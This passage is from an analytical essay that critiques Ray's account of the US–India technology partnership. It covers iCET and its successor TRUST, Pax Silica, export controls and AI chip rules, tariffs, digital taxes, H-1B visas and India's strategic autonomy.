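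Ray reaches that answer from what the governments announced, while Chaudhuri and Bhandari take the June 2023 joint statement and check what followed in several of its main fields. They separate verifiable outcomes from "momentum", which they admit nobody can check, and say that officials have a political reason to "pad" such statements. Their method lets them report progress on space, defence and chips but very little on AI. Ray's confidence is too broad to allow that distinction.

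They also report a doubt, missing from her chapter, about whether the two governments could deliver on so broad an agenda. Some insiders had begun to speak of "iCET fatigue". According to NatStrat, officials at the midterm review had added fields such as digital public infrastructure and advanced materials to an already long list. Chaudhuri and Bhandari warn that iCET should not become "a bucket for all that is possible". The two countries also wanted different things from iCET. Congressional staff were asking what India could do for the United States, especially against China, while India mainly wanted help with its own development.

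Neither text comes from a neutral observer. Chaudhuri and Bhandari had spent two years in iCET's meetings and call their method "participant observation", which makes their criticisms more persuasive than their praise. Their most useful warning was that iCET depended heavily on a few committed officials, and that all the American ones would leave under Trump. They expected iCET to get a new name or design but didn't consider this "a dealbreaker".

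### TRUST

Trump and Modi announced TRUST ("Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology"), the new name for iCET, at the White House on 13 February 2025, less than a month after Trump's inauguration. According to IMPRI's *India–US TRUST Initiative (2025)*, it was part of a wider framework, COMPACT, that also covered military and commercial ties. Jha (2025), in *TRUST REPLACES ICET NEW BRAND OLD SPIRIT*, emphasised the continuity, since TRUST again brought together governments, universities and companies and covered much the same technologies. Chaudhuri, writing two months later, described what had changed.

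| | iCET | TRUST, as of April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership | The two national security advisers | Unsettled, with talk of their deputies taking over |
| AI | Research, standards and supercomputing | Data centres and access to AI processors |
| Start-ups | INDUS-X, for defence | INDUS-X, plus a similar "INDUS Innovation" for space, energy and other fields |
| Medicines | Not a main concern | Less reliance on Chinese drug ingredients, and Indian investment in the United States |
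| China | An important motive | Largely absent from how US officials described the initiative |

The joint statement also called for "verified technology vendors" and for the protection of sensitive technologies, which mattered a good deal to the American side. It set deadlines too, with the phrase "this year" appearing five times. But officials told Chaudhuri that progress would depend largely on a trade agreement and changes to India's law on liability for nuclear accidents, both of which were outside TRUST.

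AI gained the most. The two leaders promised a "U.S.-India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure" by the end of 2025. It was meant to help companies invest in large data centres in India and obtain the processors to run them, with controls to stop the technology from leaking. Chaudhuri describes AI as one of the easier parts of the statement to negotiate. That seems plausible, because American companies wanted to sell computing capacity and India wanted it, whereas under iCET the two sides had mostly discussed how to govern AI.

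Officials hoped to have the roadmap ready for a Quad summit in India that autumn. The summit didn't take place in 2025, and no published roadmap could be found. By late summer, during a crisis over tariffs, TRUST had "withered as rapidly as the bilateral partnership", according to ORF America's *How to Rebuild the U.S.-India Relationship Through TRUST*. The State Department and the National Security Council had closed the technology offices that handled the work.

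Ray predicted that institutional ties would carry the partnership through the elections, but some of those institutions disappeared. Chaudhuri and Bhandari were right to worry about the people involved, but they worried too little about what would happen when those people left.

### Pax Silica and the return of momentum

The partnership recovered somewhat in February 2026, when India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. On 20 February India signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI, semiconductors and supply chains. Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, attended with the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, and the American official Jacob Helberg. The United States had launched the group in Washington in December 2025. Its partners included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel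 and the United Arab Emirates (Republic World, 2026).

India's signature was not a great surprise, but it came sooner than Bhandari had expected (*India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). Pax Silica also brought back a theme that American officials had kept out of TRUST. At the signing, Gor contrasted the members' choice of "freedom" with the use of technology to monitor and control people, an implicit reference to China.

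The two countries also signed an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which promises an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship", according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Neither document is the 2025 roadmap. The clearest commitments that week were commercial, including $15 billion from Google for infrastructure in India.

TRUST survives at least in name. After a visit to India in 2026, Sarah Rogers, an American under secretary of state, described an event in Delhi where she and Gor had promoted it, according to India Weekly. For AI, ORF America's *Why Technology Alliances Matter* points to a "credible roadmap" that ORF America wrote with another American think tank, which suggests that the governments' own version was still missing or wasn't much use. CSIS is more positive and credits iCET, TRUST and the Quad's working groups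 with turning broad political agreement into arrangements for particular sectors.

### Ray on India's approach to AI

Searches found nothing by Ray on TRUST or Pax Silica. In autumn 2025, she compared the two countries' approaches to AI in an Atlantic Council piece on the coming New Delhi summit. She calls the American approach "techno-nationalist" and says a handful of very large companies drive it. She says India wants governments to help create AI systems as well as buy and regulate them, and to concentrate on fields such as health, farming and education. It also favours a "techno-legal" method, in which engineers build legal requirements into a system from the start. India's data-sharing framework, for example, provides for "consent managers", institutions through which people control who may use their data.

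The contrast is useful but slightly oversimplified. IBM is a partner in the government-backed BharatGen project, one of her own examples of India's home-grown AI. At the summit, American officials proposed their own version of AI sovereignty, in which other countries would build national capabilities on American chips, cloud services and models, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). A country that accepts this proposal can still decide what the systems are for, but it will depend on American suppliers to keep them running.

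Ray's main criticism was of India. The summit's organisers had made "Safe and Trusted AI" one of seven themes, and she argued that the other six depended on it. She gave the example of an AI system that advises small farmers on pests and crops. If its developers train it for average accuracy, it may fail in extreme weather, when a confident wrong forecast can do a farmer more harm than a hesitant right one. The developers therefore have to design it to minimise harm as well as error, because a later safety check cannot change what the system optimises for. She also noted that India's AI Safety Institute was not yet on the summit's agenda. Brookings' account of the summit supports her concern about priorities, reporting that participants moved away from safety as the organising idea and towards adoption and development.

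## Export controls and other sources of friction

Near the end of her Observer Research Foundation chapter, Ray lists the obstacles that remained in April 2024. The two countries had different ideas of fair competition online, tariffs and other barriers restricted trade, India had peculiar procurement standards, and American immigration policy periodically caused resentment. Ray does not list export controls, which several analysts of the partnership treat as the main problem.

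### Two licensing systems and one exception

An American company that wants to send sensitive technology to India must determine which of two sets of rules applies. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, military equipment and the technical knowledge behind them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods such as advanced chips.

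STA-1 status, which exempts many exports to India from individual licences, is an exception within the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so it doesn't apply to anything on the State Department's list of arms.

In an endnote, Ray calls the status "exceptional" because only treaty allies had held it before. That isn't quite right, since the neutral countries Austria, Ireland and Switzerland already had it. But India did stand out because it was, and still is, outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports.

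Companies have made little use of STA-1. Bhandari (2024), in *U.S.-India Tech Partnership Through the Lens of U.S. Export Controls*, puts the trade under it at about $7.7 million in 2022, out of $47.2 billion in American exports to India. This makes it hard to accept Ray's view that STA-1 deserves much credit for the revival of joint defence work.

BIS reviewed licence applications worth $1.4 billion for India that year, or about 3 percent of exports (Bhandari gives 2.5 percent, but the figures work out nearer to 3). Such a small share may mean that the controls hardly matter, or that companies expect a refusal and don't apply, in which case most of the damage doesn't appear in the statistics. Bhandari considers the two explanations equally plausible.

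An earlier article by the same analyst, *Forging a High-Technology Partnership Between the United States and India* (Bhandari 2023), gives reasons to believe this, at least for arms and space technology. Bhandari warned that ITAR could thwart iCET's promise of easier access to technology. A licence is supposed to take at most sixty days, but national security exceptions can extend this, and a case that has to go to Congress can take another ninety. Some Indian start-ups give up because of the wait and the legal bills. Those that open an American office have to keep controlled information from their own Indian staff. Officials can also return an application without approving or denying it, and the State Department doesn't include these cases in its count of denials.

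Export controls can contribute to lost sales that licence statistics would not record. The best example is from 2011, when India dropped Lockheed Martin and Boeing from a competition to supply fighter aircraft. According to an American military study that Bhandari cites, one reason was that each order of spare parts would have needed its own ITAR clearance.

In *Navigating Export Controls in U.S.-India Relations* (2025), Dhruva Jaishankar, who heads ORF America, gives a more mixed account. He reports that more Indian applications have been succeeding, but that Indian officials and businesses still find the system "baffling and cumbersome". Neither country has a single office that handles everything. Parts of the American bureaucracy still worry about India's missile and nuclear programmes and its relations with Russia and Iran, which has complicated India's attempts to get general permission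 for quantum technology, among other things. India also adds to the delay, because its own system favours individual licences over general ones, and it objects to American checks on how buyers use the goods.

Ray came closest to discussing export controls on the Brookings podcast. She said many Indian universities were still waiting for basic components for quantum research, either because funding was late or because of "some trade restriction somewhere", with parts "sitting in a port awaiting some approval". She didn't say whose restriction or approval she meant, and parts in a port could just as well be waiting for Indian customs.

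Ray's omission of export controls matters more for iCET than for trade in general. iCET was about jet engines, satellites, supercomputers and quantum devices, which the controls cover. Most trade between the two countries needs no licence, so a general list of frictions can reasonably start with tariffs and taxes.

### India and the AI chip rules

The rules on AI chips show how fast India's position can change. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, remained cut off. India was in the large group between them. The Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* describes the main ways Indian buyers could still have got chips. The limits on chip purchases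 are in units of Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training AI models.

| Route | Limit | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders | 1,700 per company per year | No licence, but not for training the most advanced models |
| Individual licences | 50,000 for all of India from 2025 to 2027 | 100,000 if India signed an agreement with Washington |
| Approved data-centre companies | 100,000 per company in 2025, rising to 320,000 by 2027 | American security standards and a supply chain independent of China |

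More powerful chips would have used up the allowance faster. An approved company could have installed 100,000 H100s in 2025 but only about 43,500 of the newer B200s.

These limits were well above the 10,000 to 18,000 chips that the Indian government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, was aiming for nationwide. They were more likely to constrain private data centres. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) predicted that India would reach the 50,000 cap quickly and argued for a higher one. The rule also barred the big American cloud companies from putting more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country in India's group.

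None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). A new BIS rule formally rescinded it, effective 19 November 2026.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restores licence requirements for several existing groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips sold there will end up in China. India isn't among the five or in the existing groups, so an American company can apparently send advanced chips to an ordinary Indian customer without a licence, and there is no national cap.

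A new US rule could restrict chip exports to Indian data centres with Chinese customers. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore use chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. BIS (2026) says the new rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence for chips going anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a modern AI data centre has.

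India went from a cap to no cap in less than two years, and neither decision resulted from an agreement with India. This supports the analysts who worry about export controls more than it supports Ray's shorter list, even though the Diffusion Rule never stopped a shipment. A company planning a data centre has to guess what the rules will be when it orders its chips. The Carnegie Endowment also warned in 2025 that smugglers might move to India if Washington closed other routes, and the five countries were put on the new list because of suspected smuggling.

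### Digital competition and the levy

Ray gives most space to the dispute over large technology companies, most of which are American. The Indian government sees their dominance as a threat to fair competition.

Her example is the Equalisation Levy, a tax on foreign companies that earn money online from Indian customers. She writes that India introduced it in 2016 at 2 percent for online advertising, but the rate in that year's Finance Act was 6 percent. The 2 percent rate belongs to a second charge, on foreign e-commerce operators, which India added in 2020. The US Trade Representative investigated the second charge and in January 2021 called it discriminatory, partly because 72 percent of the companies liable were American.

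India abolished the 2 percent charge in August 2024, four months after Ray's chapter appeared. It abolished the 6 percent charge in April 2025 while trying to avoid new American tariffs, which the United States imposed anyway.

The draft Digital Competition Bill of 2024 has moved much more slowly. Competition authorities usually act after a company has abused its position, but the bill would set rules in advance for the largest platforms, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does. Ray notes that it would allow fines of up to 10 percent of a company's global turnover. American companies objected, and in 2025 the ministry responsible was still telling Parliament that the bill needed further study.

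India could already impose fines on that scale without the bill. An amendment to its ordinary competition law, in force since March 2024, lets the regulator calculate penalties from global turnover. Apple, which was facing an Indian case over its app store, challenged that provision in the Delhi High Court in November 2025.

### Tariffs and procurement

When Ray wrote about tariffs in 2024, people usually complained about India's. On the Brookings podcast, Kotasthane called Indian import duties some of the highest in the world and said they had risen for four or five years. He argued that a factory in India can't export competitively if it pays heavy duties on components that nobody makes there yet. He wanted India to join global supply chains first and build local suppliers afterwards. Ray answered more generally that India had struggled between protectionism and openness since independence,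 and that its ministries disagreed about the right balance.

In August 2025 the United States raised its own tariffs on Indian goods to 50 percent. *Repairing the Breach*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS (Curtis, Martyn and Gupta 2026), describes half of this as a "reciprocal" tariff and half as a punishment for buying Russian oil. Ray's list did not include a dispute on this scale, or one in which half the tariff was a response to India's relations with Russia.

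The tariffs also affected defence. Talks on six Boeing P-8I patrol aircraft stopped in August 2025, and India confirmed the purchase only after the two governments agreed on an interim trade deal in February 2026. Curtis and colleagues still think the technology partnership remained intact through the year, citing continued American investment in Indian AI. ORF America's assessment of TRUST is less favourable, but the two can both be right, because companies can keep investing while officials stop meeting.

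The interim deal was to cut the American tariff to 18 percent. India promised to lower duties on American industrial goods and said it intended to buy $500 billion of American energy, metals and technology products over five years. Later in February the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the 2025 tariffs did not authorise them, which removed much of the basis for the bargain.

Trade talks were still under way at the end of the year. In November the US Trade Representative proposed a new 25 percent tariff on Indian imports, although India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said a deal was close, according to Business Standard's *India-US trade deal close to completion* (2026). Open Magazine's *India-US Trade Deal ‘Close to Culmination’, Says Goyal* (2026) reports that the rate could fall to 17 percent under a trade agreement. India wants better terms than competitors such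 as Vietnam and Bangladesh, and the two sides are still negotiating over agriculture and market access, according to Outlook India's *A Tariff Advantage, Not Yet A Trade Deal* (2026). By 3 December Goyal was saying that the two sides had finalised the deal several times, only for American policy or law to change, according to Times of Oman's *India-US trade deal finalised multiple times but changing US policies delayed progress* (2026).

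Ray gives no example of India's procurement standards. The best known is a 2017 order that gives preference for government contracts to suppliers whose products have at least 50 percent local content. Suppliers below 20 percent can generally bid only in global tenders. India has shown that it will relax these rules, since its 2025 trade agreement with Britain opens many central government tenders to British companies. American companies so far have only a general promise, in the February framework, that both countries will address non-tariff barriers.

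### Visas, degrees and AI talent

Ray criticizes the wait for green cards, or permanent residence permits, which lasts decades for some Indian applicants. The wait is so long because citizens of any one country can normally receive no more than 7 percent of employment-based green cards each year, however many apply. Ray hoped a bipartisan Senate bill might offer some relief. She was probably referring to a border bill that would have added 250,000 immigrant visas over five years, but it had already failed in February 2024.

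Temporary visas have since become a bigger source of friction. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States, initially for twelve months. Indians had received about 71 percent of H-1B approvals in the 2024 fiscal year. In December the US government replaced the random lottery for H-1B visas with one that favours better-paid workers, which makes it harder for new graduates to get a visa.

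Ray's long-term remedy is "two-way mobility" between the countries, with each recognising the other's qualifications. In her September 2024 article for The Diplomat, *India’s Technology Engagement Strategy*, she predicted that New Delhi would prioritise an agreement on academic degrees, like the ones India has with Britain and Australia.

An agreement between the two governments to recognize each other's degrees would help some people, because many Indian bachelor's degrees take three years and American universities and visa officials often don't accept them as equal to a four-year American degree. But universities, employers and state licensing boards, not the US government, decide what most foreign degrees are worth, and the agreement wouldn't bind them. It also wouldn't increase the number of visas, which is what Indians mainly complain about.

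The other half of the idea, that talented people might move to India or stay there, has better prospects. Ray notes that a fifth of Indian AI researchers ended up working in India in 2022, and takes this as a sign that the country was getting better at keeping them, though four-fifths still went elsewhere. Her July 2026 brief for the Atlantic Council, *India's AI playbook* (Ray, 2026), is more guarded, describing a fast-growing pool of AI talent supported by government training schemes and industry partnerships, but also "structural gaps" and a high brain drain to richer countries. The Indian embassy in Washington supported the project, which is a reason for caution about the brief's praise of the government's AI strategy.

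In the brief, Ray also counts American limits on H-1B workers among the factors that helped India's IT industry grow in the 1990s and early 2000s, along with economic liberalisation and the year-2000 software repairs. If she is right, the new visa restrictions could again send work to India. American companies already invest heavily in "global capability centres", their own technology and business offices there. But Ray warns that AI could upend India's services-led growth model if workers lack the skills to use it or companies can't absorb skilled workers.

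### Strategic autonomy

India's policy of strategic autonomy means choosing partners issue by issue, without formal alliances. This can look incoherent because India belongs to both the Quad, whose members worry about China, and BRICS, which includes China. India is also in the I2U2 group with Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

In the Diplomat article, Ray argues that these partnerships may seem "transactional and at times contradictory" but are "deeply pragmatic". Each gives India something different, and India can put more effort into one when another stalls. She writes that after the war in Gaza froze I2U2, India kept working with the other members separately. Her main example is a planned $10 billion chip project between India's Adani Group and Israel's Tower Semiconductor. That example is weaker now because Adani reportedly put the project on hold in 2025.

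The telecoms standard 5Gi better illustrates her argument, though on the podcast she used it only to show that India sometimes diverges from its Quad partners. Indian engineers designed 5Gi to carry a signal further from each mast, so that operators could cover villages with fewer masts. The International Telecommunication Union accepted it in 2020 as one of the world's 5G standards. But Indian operators didn't want it, because phones and network equipment built for the main global standard would have needed changes, and a separate Indian market would have raised prices. At the end of 2021 the Indian standards body agreed to merge 5Gi into the global standard, which adopted some of 5Gi's features.

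This kind of pragmatism causes little friction when the subject is a radio signal, but more when India wants controlled American technology. Bhandari noted in 2023 that some people in Washington think strategic autonomy makes India unpredictable, for example over the war in Ukraine, and that Congress was watching. The licensing officials whom Jaishankar describes have similar doubts, and with the oil tariff of 2025 these doubts began to cost India money. Ray says that India's pragmatism "is what makes it an attractive partner", but her evidence is India's economic and geopolitical weight, which would attract partners whatever its foreign policy was.

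India's response to the tariff dispute did match her description of how it behaves. Curtis and colleagues report that India still regards the United States as its most important partner but has gone back to hedging, building closer ties with Europe, the Middle East and Russia and seeking accommodation with China. In January 2026, India concluded negotiations on a trade agreement with the European Union.

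Ray is more critical of India's planning. Australia, Japan and the United States have published their priorities for international work on emerging technologies, she writes, but India has not, so outsiders have to infer its strategy from what it does. She had already co-written a report in 2020 calling for a coherent foreign policy on technology. On the podcast, she said that India can't copy China and invest in everything at once. She said it should take stock of where it has an advantage, and she didn't think the government had fully done so.

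India has national programmes for AI, chips and quantum technology, but foreign governments can't tell from these what India wants from them or would offer in return. This is a problem for Ray because the flexibility she admires depends partly on leaving such things unsaid. A published list of priorities would help American officials decide which licences to speed up, but it would also show Russia and China where they rank.
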